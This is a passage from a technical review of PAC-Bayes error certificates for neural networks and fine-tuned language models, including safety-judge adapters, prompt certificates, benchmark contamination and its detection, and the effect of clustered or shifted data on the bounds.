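| *Target's test error* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

Earlier bounds that apply to an unmodified network did far worse. One based on the size of the weights was vacuous by many orders of magnitude, and another based on dividing the input space gave bounds of 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10.

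The PAC-Bayes surrogates' own certificates were good, at 2.3% on MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10, but accounting for disagreement roughly doubled both. Bazinet and colleagues attribute the increase to the randomness of the surrogate's predictions and the correction for estimating disagreement from a limited number of draws. Their surrogates were also separately trained networks, whereas the machine-parts engineers would compare two versions of the same network, which should agree more often.

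The method is inherently weak when the target is more accurate than the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the noisy surrogate had a test error of 11.3%, about twice the target's. Every image that the target classifies correctly and the surrogate misclassifies counts as a disagreement, so the target's improvements over the surrogate raise its error bound. This bound can never be lower than the surrogate's own.

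One remedy is to train the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled data. The disagreement bound must then hold for every surrogate that training could have produced, so the penalty for the surrogate's complexity appears twice. Bazinet and colleagues report that they obtained their tightest upper bounds without this step.

Disagreement can also be used to limit how much a later change to the network could raise its error rate. For example, companies often round a network's weights to fewer bits to make it faster. For two language models that classify Amazon reviews, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the disagreement between the original and a 4-bit version at about 2%, so rounding could add at most about two percentage points to the error rate. They obtained these bounds even though the rounded models were still too large for a useful certificate based on compression. The machine-parts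 engineers can account for rounding without a separate step by comparing the noisy network directly with the rounded one they will ship.

Labels are still very valuable. For the best CIFAR-10 ceiling in the table, 17.4%, the disagreement test alone used 9,000 images. If the target misclassified 4 of 70 labelled held-out images, which is close to its actual error rate, the binomial bound would give a ceiling of about 16% at the same confidence.

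## Certificates for fine-tuned language models

Researchers mostly certify language models as single networks without noise, which avoids the gap between the noisy network and the deployed one. They round the trained parameters to a grid to keep the divergence from the prior finite. The penalty in the bound is then the length of the file that stores those parameters.

### File length as the penalty

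Fine-tuning with an adapter leaves a language model's billions of pre-trained weights frozen. The prior P is centred on the pre-trained model. If the engineers fix that model before they draw the certification sample, P and the posterior Q share its weights, and only the change from it adds to the divergence.

Suppose that a fixed program turns files into adapters, and that no valid file is the beginning of another. A file can meet this condition by starting with its own length. Kraft's inequality, a standard result in coding theory, then guarantees that the sum of 2^(−length) over all valid files is at most 1. P can therefore give each adapter a probability of at least 2^(−b), where b is the length of its file in bits. If Q puts all its probability on that adapter,

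KL(Q,P) ≤ b ln 2

so each bit adds at most 0.693 nats. This is a union bound in which shorter files get a larger share of δ. It covers every possible file at once, so the engineers can train the adapter in any way they like and use all their labelled examples for both training and certification.

The file must contain everything that depends on the sample and is needed to rebuild the adapter. Lamb and colleagues include the rounded numbers, the scale factors that convert them back to weights, the random seed and a record of which settings they chose. Recording a choice among 22 settings adds only five bits. The file must also include any prompt chosen using the sample, but a prompt written before anyone saw the sample adds no bits.

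### Safety judges

Lamb and colleagues certified safety judges built from five guard models: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They needed very short files, so the design of the adapter mattered most.

A standard LoRA adapter adds the product BA of two thin trained matrices to each frozen weight matrix. Even at rank one, an adapter for the smaller Llama Guard has about 700,000 trained numbers. TinyLoRA, an earlier method, computes fixed matrices from the frozen weights and a random seed, and trains only a few numbers that control how to combine them. Its smallest version trains one number per layer, so the adapter for the larger Llama Guard, which has 32 layers, is 32 numbers.

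Each of these numbers is stored in two bits as −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor, for 64 bits in total. Storing a separate 16-bit scale factor for every layer adds 512 bits, which brings the total to 576. LoRA-GT, Lamb and colleagues' version, uses one scale factor for the whole network, which reduces the total to 80 bits. Encoding the file's length adds 11 bits, so the penalty is about 63 nats. If the judge gets 15% of 792 examples wrong and δ = 0.05, sharing the scale factor lowers the ceiling on its true error rate from about 65% to 34%, before counting the bits for the seed and settings.

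The table shows the ranges across the five models at 95% confidence. LoRA-XS is an adapter of intermediate size.

| Dataset | Examples | LoRA-GT: test error | LoRA-GT: ceiling | LoRA-XS: ceiling | Standard LoRA: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% | 96.1–99.6% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% | 88.5–96.5% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% | 31.5–39.7% | 10.6–11.8% |
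| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% | 21.3–24.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the LoRA-GT error bounds are only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points above the test errors. Standard LoRA gave vacuous bounds on every dataset because its files took up between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even the smallest file would give a bound of about 93% on BeaverTails if the judge got 14.6% of the sample wrong. Lowering that bound to 20% would take roughly 57 million labelled examples.

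Lamb and colleagues say that using tiny adapters generally reduces accuracy only slightly. That is fair for most of the BeaverTails results, but the smaller Llama Guard made errors on 28.2% of the Aegis test set with LoRA-GT, compared with 11.8% with standard LoRA. Most of the loss on BeaverTails was present before rounding, so it comes from training so few parameters.

The best amount of rounding depends on the sample size. Using four bits per number instead of two adds 64 bits to the 32-number adapter. In the example with 792 examples and a 15% error, this raises the ceiling from 34% to about 40%, so two-bit rounding is better unless it adds more than about five points of error. With 300,567 examples, the extra bits raise the ceiling by only about 0.2 points. Consistent with this, Lamb and colleagues found that two bits gave lower average ceilings on the two small datasets and four bits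 gave lower ones on the two large datasets.

They also certified the Brier score, but their claim of non-vacuous results needs a qualification here. A judge that gives every example a probability of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. All five ceilings for Egida (0.307 to 0.337) and one of the five for OpenAI Moderation are above this. The ceilings for Aegis and BeaverTails are all below it.

An adapter's certificate should also be better than the one the guard model could get without fine-tuning. The unmodified model needs no file, so an ordinary test on the same examples can certify it if it was not trained on them. On Egida, the best LoRA-GT ceiling was 36.0%. The unmodified model would match or beat that ceiling if its error on the 792 examples were at most about 32%. Fine-tuning therefore improves the guarantee on a dataset this small only if the original guard model was quite poor at the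 task.

### Models that generate answers

A safety judge chooses between two labels, whereas a model that solves mathematics problems writes a long answer, drawing each token (a word or part of a word) at random. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended description-length certificates to models that write such answers. During training, a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests on generated code, and the model learns from the resulting reward. The certificate is a lower bound on accuracy, which is equivalent to an upper bound on the error rate.

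The randomness is awkward because its distribution depends on the adapter. Zhu and colleagues remove this dependence with the *Gumbel-max construction*. At each step, the model gives every possible next token v a score s_v. With sampling temperature τ, one can choose the token by computing

next token = the v with the largest s_v/τ + ξ_v

where each ξ_v is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, the standard Gumbel distribution. This selects each token with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. If we draw all the ξ values in advance, the answer is a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the adapter. The noise has the same distribution for every adapter, so it does not have to be part of the prior or the file.

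Suppose that the measured accuracy comes from n answers to each of m₀ prompts, picked at random from m training prompts. With an adapter file of C bits, the floor is this accuracy minus

√(ln(3/δ)/(2m₀)) + (1 + 1/√n) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ))/(2m))

The first term accounts for testing only some of the prompts. Zhu and colleagues used 4,096 prompts with 64 answers to each, which makes this term 2.2 percentage points at δ = 0.05.

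To get short files without losing too much accuracy, they trained in stages. They first trained a rank-64 adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters. This adapted model then taught a student with a TinyLoRA adapter of 3,984 numbers. The student generated its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, a method called on-policy distillation. Finally, they rounded the numbers in the student's adapter to five levels. The bound depends only on this final adapter, so the large teacher adds nothing to the penalty.

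The last column below is calculated from their formula and agrees with their reported range of 6 to 11 points.

| Domain | Training prompts | Adapter file | Floor below measured accuracy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

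The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, and the floors were 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. Training the tiny adapter by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the floor by 15% on average.

Zhu and colleagues tried ten levels of rounding, kept the one with the best bound, and added four bits to the file to account for this choice. But the 2.2-point term also assumes that they chose the adapter without looking at the 4,096 test prompts. If they measured all ten versions on those prompts, the term should be 2.8 points.

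A more basic objection to the practical value of these floors is that most of the prompts were available for an ordinary held-out test. Each training run used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64). Even if the teacher and student runs at all three learning rates used different prompts, they would have used fewer than 77,000 of the 438,908 or more in each domain. Testing the student on 4,096 unused prompts would give a floor only 1.9 points below its measured accuracy, and the same test could certify the more accurate teacher. The results still indicate how little information a useful fine-tuning change needs to contain.

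### Treating dropout masks as outside noise

Zhu and colleagues also allow randomness from outside the model, such as the responses of a software tool, if the distribution of that randomness does not depend on the adapter. Dropout masks with a fixed drop rate meet the same condition. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss dropout, so the extension that follows is an unpublished inference from their argument.

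If we draw a fresh mask z for each labelled example and treat each pair as a single data point, the data points are still independent draws from one distribution. For a given adapter, the prediction is a deterministic function of the input and the mask, so the ordinary description-length bound applies. It bounds the true risk, which here is the average error over new examples and new masks, or the Gibbs risk of the dropout network.

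The divergence is finite because the trained weights lie on a grid. Under P, the adapter and the mask are both random, while under Q the adapter is the trained one and the mask is drawn in the same way as under P. The masks therefore cancel, and the divergence depends only on the length of the adapter file. The masks also cancel in Dhayalkar's bound, but that bound leaves out the trained weights, which the file length accounts for here.

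If the machine-parts engineers could fine-tune their network with an 80-bit adapter and still get 5% of the 10,000 photographs wrong with dropout on, the ceiling on its error rate with dropout on would be about 8.0%. They would need only one pass through the photographs, with no separate correction for the randomly drawn masks, because each photograph and its mask form one data point. If they chose the drop rate using the sample, they would have to add the rate to the file. Drop rates learned for individual units would take more bits.

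The same argument covers MC dropout. We can treat the T masks used for one prediction as a single noise variable, so the bound applies directly to the error rate of the averaged prediction. This avoids the factor of two that arises when bounding the error of a majority vote through the Gibbs risk.

However, turning dropout off leaves the adapter's file length and penalty unchanged, and the certificate then applies to the network the engineers want to deploy. Noise can lower a certificate based on Gaussian distributions because it makes P and Q overlap more. In this construction, noise affects only the measured error, so MC dropout is worthwhile only if averaging makes the predictions more accurate.

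### Certifying a prompt

Fine-tuning can also leave the model unchanged and search for a better prompt. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so it can provide the prior over prompts. If Q puts all its probability on one prompt, the divergence is −ln P(prompt), so natural-sounding prompts add less to the penalty than strange ones.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this on Gemini 2.0 Flash with 150 to 300 labelled comments from ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset. They used an automatic search to find prompts that minimised the bound. To make relevant prompts more probable, they put a short handwritten description of the task before each one when computing P. The best prompt was "Is this hate speech?", with a penalty of 17.4 nats. It misclassified 13.1% of 160 training comments and had a test error of 11.2%. The bound on its error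 was 46.8% at 90% confidence. Without the description, the search found a different prompt with a penalty of 44.5 nats and a bound of 88.2%.

The paper's formula is r + √(2rK) + 2K, which would give an upper bound of 61% for the best prompt. The reported 46.8% matches r + √(2rK) + K, the tighter version that García-Pérez and colleagues proved. Inverting the binary kl exactly would lower the bound further, to about 37%.

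Two other details affect the validity of these certificates. The standard bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance, but the search tested promising prompts on more comments, so the sample size depended on the results. Madras and colleagues also tried a task description optimised to make prompts from an earlier search more probable. They do not say whether that search used separate comments. If it did not, the prior depended on the certification sample.

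A prompt chosen without data may again be a better option. Madras and colleagues' handwritten prompt, "Does this input contain hate speech?", misclassified 20% of the comments in one run. An ordinary test with that result on 160 comments would give a ceiling of about 27% on the error rate, with no penalty for the prompt. The bound may still help guide a search. The two prompts optimised for the bound with a task description had the lowest test errors, though all the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

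### How much noise an adapter would need

To certify an adapter with Gaussian noise, engineers can centre P on the adapter's initial values and fix the frozen model in advance, as before. A standard adapter starts with a random A and a B of zero, so P is centred on the pre-trained model. Dropout usually acts only on the adapter's input, which removes columns of A, so the factor 1 − ρ in McAllester's penalty applies to A but not to B.

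If the noisy adapter gets 5% of 10,000 examples wrong and the engineers want to bound its error at 10% with δ = 0.05, the divergence can be at most about 159 nats. Any correction for estimating the noisy error would lower this limit. The table applies McAllester's formula with a drop rate of 0.1 for the whole adapter, which slightly understates the noise required.

| Adapter | Trained numbers | Noise needed, relative to the typical change in a number |
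|---|---|---|
| Rank 16, two matrices per layer, Llama-2 7B | 8.4 million | about 150 times |
| Rank 1, all linear layers, Llama Guard 3 1B | 705,000 | about 45 times |
| TinyLoRA in Zhu and colleagues' students | 3,984 | 3.4 times |
| One number per layer, Llama Guard 3 8B | 32 | 0.3 times |

Noise 150 times as large as the fine-tuning change would probably drown out what the adapter had learned. Standard adapters therefore seem as hard to certify with noise as with file lengths, unless engineers learn the prior from part of the data. Even then, as with image classifiers, the certificate would have to improve on a held-out test of the adapter at the prior's centre.

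For tiny adapters, noise might do better than rounding. If the noise is as wide as the typical change, each number adds 0.5 nats to the penalty, compared with 1.4 nats for a two-bit number. The 32-number adapter would have a penalty of 16 nats instead of 63. With 792 examples and a 15% error, the ceiling would be about 25% instead of 34%. It would still need small corrections for choosing the noise width and estimating the noisy error. But the noise could raise the measured error to about 22% before the advantage disappeared, so this seems worth testing.

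Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that optimised noise could in principle tighten their certificates. They chose judges without noise partly because companies usually deploy a single fixed judge, and partly because estimating the noisy error and using random weights in deployment require extra computation. For a classifier, the estimation need not require too much computation. The earlier correction used 150,000 random draws, half the number of BeaverTails examples that the judges classified anyway. Using random weights in deployment is the bigger obstacle, although a disintegrated bound would let a company deploy a single random draw of the weights.

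### Do Bayesian adapters already provide certificates?

Several methods already add noise to adapters for purposes other than certification. Lin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to both A and B, train with a KL penalty, and evaluate accuracy, calibration and resource use. Their penalty cannot serve directly as the divergence in a certificate, because they learn parts of the prior, including its covariances, along with the posterior.

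Other Bayesian methods draw adapters from an approximate posterior by adding noise to gradient descent. In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on relative Fisher information, a measure of how far such a sampler's distribution is from its target. This measure can be small even when the sampler gives the wrong weight to well-separated groups of solutions, and it does not measure error on new data. A PAC-Bayes certificate would need the divergence between the sampler's actual output distribution and a fixed prior, but that output distribution usually has no formula.

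PAC-tuning, a 2023 method for fine-tuning language models, is closer to certification because it trains on a PAC-Bayes bound. It first learns how much noise the weights can tolerate, then continues training with noise of that size. But engineers would still have to compute a valid bound for the final weights, as with Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues' trainable priors. It is unclear whether anyone has done this for a noisy adapter of ordinary size.

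### A claim of non-vacuous bounds for standard LoRA

Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports bounds of this kind that appear to contradict Lamb and colleagues' results. Guo used a Gaussian prior for rank-16 adapters with 8.4 to 41.9 million trained parameters. The adapted models were versions of Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of roughly 50,000 instructions with answers. The losses below are cross-entropies that Guo divided by about 10.8, so a loss of 1 corresponds to giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

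| Model | Training loss | Bound counting documents | Bound counting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.847 | 1.148 | 0.918 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.791 | 1.117 | 0.873 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.724 | 1.071 | 0.822 |

When Guo counts each document as one example, all three bounds exceed 1 and are vacuous. They fall below 1 only when each token counts as one example, although tokens in the same document depend on one another. Lamb and colleagues count each labelled prompt or conversation as one example.

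The token-level bounds are also very weak. The lowest, 0.822, corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 8.9 nats per token, the loss from spreading probability evenly over about 7,000 tokens. The training losses are roughly 8 to 9 nats per token, whereas a working language model normally has a loss of a few nats at most. Either these models barely worked or the table uses a different scale from the one stated.

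Very wide noise could explain the high training losses, if those losses include the noise. For the 7B model, the document-level bound is 0.301 above the training loss. With 50,000 documents, that gap allows a divergence of at most about 9,000 nats, or 0.001 nats per trained parameter, so the noise would have to be about 20 times the typical fine-tuning change.

Guo's worked example raises further doubt. For a rank-16 adapter trained on 2,000 documents, the thesis gives a complexity term of about 0.18. But the accompanying expression, √(r(d + k)/N), is about 8 when r = 16, d + k = 8,192 and N = 2,000, and about 65 when all 64 adapted matrices are included, as the theorem requires. The notation hides constant and logarithmic factors, but the thesis does not give values for them that would reduce the result to 0.18.

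Lamb and colleagues present more convincing results because they list what each file contains and certify an error rate that a customer can interpret. The two works disagree less than they seem to, since neither gives a non-vacuous bound for a standard adapter when each document or conversation counts once.

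## When the pre-trained model has seen the certification data

An adapter's file length measures only the change from the frozen model, so the frozen model is part of the prior P and must be independent of the certification examples, although it may depend on the distribution they come from. A network pre-trained on a million other photographs of machine parts, even from the same factory, is a valid and excellent starting point for P, but one pre-trained on the company's own 10,000 labelled photographs, or on resized copies of them, is invalid.

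*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) lists three levels of contamination: exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and other items from the same distribution. A PAC-Bayes bound requires that the pre-training data contain no exact copies of the certification examples, but the data may contain other draws from the same distribution. Whether it may contain items with the same meaning depends on where they came from. If thousands of programmers independently wrote a function that flattens a nested list, a model trained on their code will also do well on new tasks of that sort. But a model trained on paraphrases of the certification examples has an advantage on those examples that it will not have on new ones.

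### A tight and false certificate

Suppose the company posted its 10,000 labelled photographs on a public website two years ago, and the developer of the pre-trained network collected them. The network memorised the labels, so it gets 1% of these photographs wrong but 20% of new ones. Fine-tuning has almost nothing left to correct, so the weights hardly move and the divergence is only 20 nats. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives a ceiling of 1.9% on the error rate, about a tenth of the true value.

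The engineers may have followed every step correctly after downloading the network, but the memorisation happened during pre-training, and the formula adds nothing to the bound for that. The divergence and confidence term add up to 28 nats here, but they would have to add up to about 1,810 for the bound to reach 20% with a measured error of 1%.

A held-out bound fails in the same way if the pre-training data include the held-out examples. But only those examples have to be absent from the pre-training data, whereas a PAC-Bayes certificate requires the whole certification sample to be absent.

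A small leak raises the error ceiling only a little if the engineers know its size, though in practice they rarely do. The earlier safety judge, with an 80-bit adapter and a 15% error on 792 examples, has a ceiling of 33.6%. If at most 79 of those examples leaked and they were otherwise typical, the engineers can assume the worst case, in which every error fell on the other 713, and compute the bound on those alone. This raises the ceiling to 37%. If half the examples might have leaked, the ceiling rises to 59%, which is worse than guessing.

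### How often benchmarks leak

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models (models before any fine-tuning for chat) on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other test questions that were not in the input. Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the reference answer.

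For ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, Qin and colleagues found leaks of 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HumanEval leakage was 74% for MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Hy3-preview-Base. When they marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. These losses don't measure how much the leaks inflated the scores, because a model might have solved some of the leaked items anyway. The probe can also miss leaks, and Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not show that the training data were clean.

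Closed models have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated search for leaks from a benchmark of real software bugs. GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to elicit memorized details. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

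Searching the training data directly is more informative, but few developers publish it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. One of its reinforcement-learning datasets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. The search also found items with equivalent content for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalent items.

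Many of the MBPP matches may be independent solutions to common programming problems, which would not invalidate a certificate. The number of near copies alone therefore doesn't show how far off a certificate would be. A more useful measure comes from an experiment in which Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Copied half | Other half |
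|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |

If the copied half were the certification sample, the difference between the last two columns would be the amount by which the measured error was too low. It is less than a point for MuSR and about 14 points for MBPP. The improvement on the other half is real for new items of the same kind, so a certificate may take credit for it. (The ZebraLogic comparison is less reliable because Olmo 3 had already seen many of the items in both halves.)

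The advantage a model gains from leaked answers can also fade during training and return after fine-tuning. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, added five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets to the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. They used four small models and compared each with a version trained without the copies. By the end of the run, the contaminated models' advantage had nearly vanished. After further training on clean data for the same tasks, an advantage of roughly two to four points reappeared in most cases. An auditor who tests only the frozen checkpoint could therefore miss a leak that lowers the measured error after fine-tuning.

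### What a detector can establish

Someone without access to the training data has to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a method called CoDeC, which works as follows:

1. Record the average log-probability that the model assigns to the text of one example.
2. Put another example from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
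3. Repeat this for the whole dataset and report the share of examples for which the added text lowered the model's confidence.

An extra example usually helps a model with unfamiliar data by showing it the format and style, but it adds little with memorised data and can disrupt recall. Across models with known training data, CoDeC scored a training dataset higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of comparisons, while three older methods did so in 76–90%. About 100 examples were enough for a stable score.

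However, an auditor cannot use CoDeC to determine whether a prior is valid. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. They acknowledge that training on other data from the same distribution can produce a high score, and the theorem allows such training. A high score is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model saw the certification examples.

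Comparing the judge's error rates on the certification sample and on freshly collected examples is a more direct check. If it gets 15% of the certification sample wrong but 45% of several hundred new examples from the same source, its true error rate is almost certainly above the certified ceiling of 33.6%. But the new examples also give a held-out bound. If the judge got 15% of just 200 of them wrong, the Chernoff ceiling would be 22%, well below the certified 33.6%.

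### The models behind the certified safety judges

Lamb and colleagues state the independence condition correctly and point out that it allows the frozen guard models to contain knowledge of the general task. They write that they are "not aware" of the four benchmarks being in those models' training data, but this doesn't establish independence.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a pre-trained model has seen the certification data. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety evaluation, lists the training data of Llama Guard 3 as HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, plus in-house data, and that of Qwen3Guard as in-house data. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic examples, many generated from seed prompts whose origin it does not give. It evaluates the models on OpenAI Moderation, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, so the developers had access to these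 benchmarks.

For Aegis and BeaverTails, the certification samples are the public *training* splits. A guard model may have been trained on them, because even a developer who keeps test sets out of the training data has no such reason to exclude training sets. The separate test splits offer some reassurance, because none of the reported ceilings is below the corresponding test error.

Test error is less informative for Egida and OpenAI Moderation because Lamb and colleagues split each dataset at random into certification and test examples. If a guard model had seen the entire dataset, both parts would look equally easy. The judges' test errors of 13–20% on these datasets suggest the guard models had not memorised most of the answers, but don't rule out a partial leak. Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024 and the Egida paper from 2025, so an exact leak seems less likely for that pair.

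### Dependence without copied examples

A model can depend on the certification sample even if none of its examples entered the training data. For instance, developers often choose among saved checkpoints by their benchmark scores. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used accuracy on three visual benchmarks to guide the choice of a teacher model for image tools, then trained the final Nemotron 3.5 Super model to match this teacher and several others. If someone later fine-tuned that model and certified it on one of those benchmarks, the prior would depend on the certification sample.

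Picking the best of 100 checkpoints adds only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the penalty if the developer reports how many checkpoints there were. But developers also use benchmark results to adjust data mixtures, learning rates and stopping times. Two hundred such decisions with four options each could add 277 nats, more than four times the safety judge's penalty of 63.

Teacher models can also pass on information about the certification sample. In Zhu and colleagues' certificates, the length of the adapter file accounted for anything the teacher passed on to the adapter, but it cannot account for what a teacher passed on while helping to build the frozen model. For Qwen3Guard, other Qwen models labelled much of the training data, and a larger one later helped to correct the labels. If any of those models had learned the certification answers, they could have passed them on through new examples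 that no text-matching filter would catch.

### Using one sample repeatedly

Suppose the engineers build judges on 20 frozen guard models, certify them all on the same 792 examples and report the best. As with any list of priors, they must compute each certificate with δ/20, or 0.0025, which adds ln 20 = 3.0 nats. Alternatively, they can record the choice of model in the adapter file. This takes log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, which is also 3.0 nats, or 3.5 nats if rounded up to five bits.

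This calculation requires a list made in advance. If each result influences which guard model the engineers build next, 20 attempts can involve far more than 20 candidates. With only "pass" or "fail" after each attempt, there are two possible second attempts, four possible third attempts and so on, for a total of about a million. If the engineers see each ceiling to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, each attempt has about 1,000 possible results. For a judge with a 15% error and a 63-nat penalty, the ceilings would be:

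| Attempts on the same 792 examples | Added nats | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 33.6% |
| 20, listed in advance | 3.0 | 34.0% |
| 1,000, listed in advance | 6.9 | 34.6% |
| 20 in sequence, seeing only pass or fail | 13.9 | 35.6% |
| 20 in sequence, seeing each ceiling | 131 | 49% |

Even the last two rows assume that the engineers decided in advance how they would choose each next attempt, and that they learned nothing else about the sample. Someone who reads the misclassified examples learns much more than a single number. With a public benchmark, the choice of guard model may also reflect years of other people's results. Nobody can list the choices that different results would have led to, so the formula has no usable value of K.

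Dziugaite and Roy use *max-information*, a more general measure of such dependence. If it is k nats, any event involving the prior and the sample is at most e^k times as likely as it would be if the two were independent. A certificate's failure probability could therefore rise from δ to e^k·δ, and restoring it to δ would add k nats to the penalty. When the reuse is undeclared, it is difficult to find an upper limit on k.

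### Remedies and their limits

The cleanest solution is to collect the certification sample after the frozen model's weights have been released. The machine-parts company could download a network, record a cryptographic hash of the file and only then photograph and label new parts. The release date is a safer threshold than the developer's stated training cut-off, because later fine-tuning stages may use newer data. A hosted model doesn't offer the same protection if the provider can update it without notice. New examples can still contain old material, as in SWE-bench Verified, where the bugs came from public code repositories whose fixes were already online. Once the company publishes its sample, the sample may be unsafe for certifying adapters of later models.

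Private data stay useful for longer. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, password protection for published datasets, and canary strings, which are distinctive strings that mark a file for exclusion from training. But a paraphrase usually loses the string, and a private sample still becomes less reliable if engineers repeatedly use its results to choose models. New benchmarks can also have other faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer leaks there, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) dates the withdrawal of that recommendation to July 2026.

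Differential privacy limits how much the prior can depend on the certification data. In Dziugaite and Roy's bound, a private prior with ε = 0.1 adds about 0.0065 to the right-hand side for 10,000 examples. But ordinary differential privacy protects against changes to only one training record. If each certification example appears in five records, as in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, the effective ε is 0.5 and the added terms grow to about 0.13, equivalent to more than 1,300 nats of divergence. The developer of the frozen model would also have had to train it privately from the start, because a company that downloads the model cannot add this protection afterwards.

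Whichever remedy the engineers choose, an auditor needs a dated record that includes the hash and release date of the frozen model, the origin and collection dates of the certification sample, the list of priors, and every time anyone saw results on that sample. Qin and colleagues want developers to publish decontamination reports as standard practice. For a certificate, the report should cover paraphrases and synthetic data as well as exact matches, and explain how the developer chose between checkpoints. The company can document its own work, but it has to rely on the developer's report for the pre-training stage unless the training data are open.

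## When deployment differs from the sample

Even with a clean pre-trained model, a certificate relies on the i.i.d. assumption. If the examples in the certification sample depend on one another, the sample provides less evidence than its size suggests. If deployment draws from another distribution, the calculation may still be correct, but the error bound applies to photographs the company no longer receives. Carefully counting the independent examples can correct for dependence, but correcting for a change of distribution requires information about deployment.

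### Ten thousand photographs of 500 parts

Suppose the company photographed 500 machine parts 20 times each with a fixed camera, so that the 20 pictures of a part are identical. The network gets all 20 right or all 20 wrong, so its error on the 10,000 photographs equals its error on the 500 parts. If its true error rate is 5%, the measured error will typically be off by about one percentage point, as with any 500 independent examples. With 10,000 independent photographs, it would typically be off by about 0.2 points.

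The proof of the PAC-Bayes bound fails at the step that requires the exponential moment to be at most 2√m, or 200 for m = 10,000. The chance that the network gets all 500 parts right is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about e⁻²⁶. In that case the exponent is 10,000 × kl(0, 0.05), or 513, so this single outcome adds about e⁴⁸⁷ to the moment.

The 80-bit adapter from the earlier example gets 5% of 10,000 photographs wrong. The ceiling on its error rate is 8.0% with m = 10,000 and 24.6% with the correct m = 500.

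Near-duplicates, turns of one conversation and steps of one agent run are usually less alike than this. Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information from the correlation within clusters. With 20 examples per cluster and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the variance of the average error grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 10,000 examples give about as much information as 3,400 independent ones. But the correlation is an estimate, and a certificate requires a guaranteed limit.

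### Counting independent units

The safest fix is to average the loss within each cluster and treat that average as one example. The average lies between 0 and 1, so the binary-kl bound applies with m equal to the number of clusters. The bound then limits the error for an average cluster. If the clusters are users, someone with a thousand conversations counts as much as someone with one, which may not be what the customer wants.

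When a model takes several turns to answer a database question, Zhu and colleagues count the whole run, of up to five turns, as one draw in their proof. But their 2,544,390 questions concern only 16,583 databases, about 153 questions for each. If the certificate is meant to cover questions about *new* databases, the database is the independent unit. With m = 16,583 and questions spread evenly across the databases, the floor would be about 44 points below the measured accuracy instead of 6.

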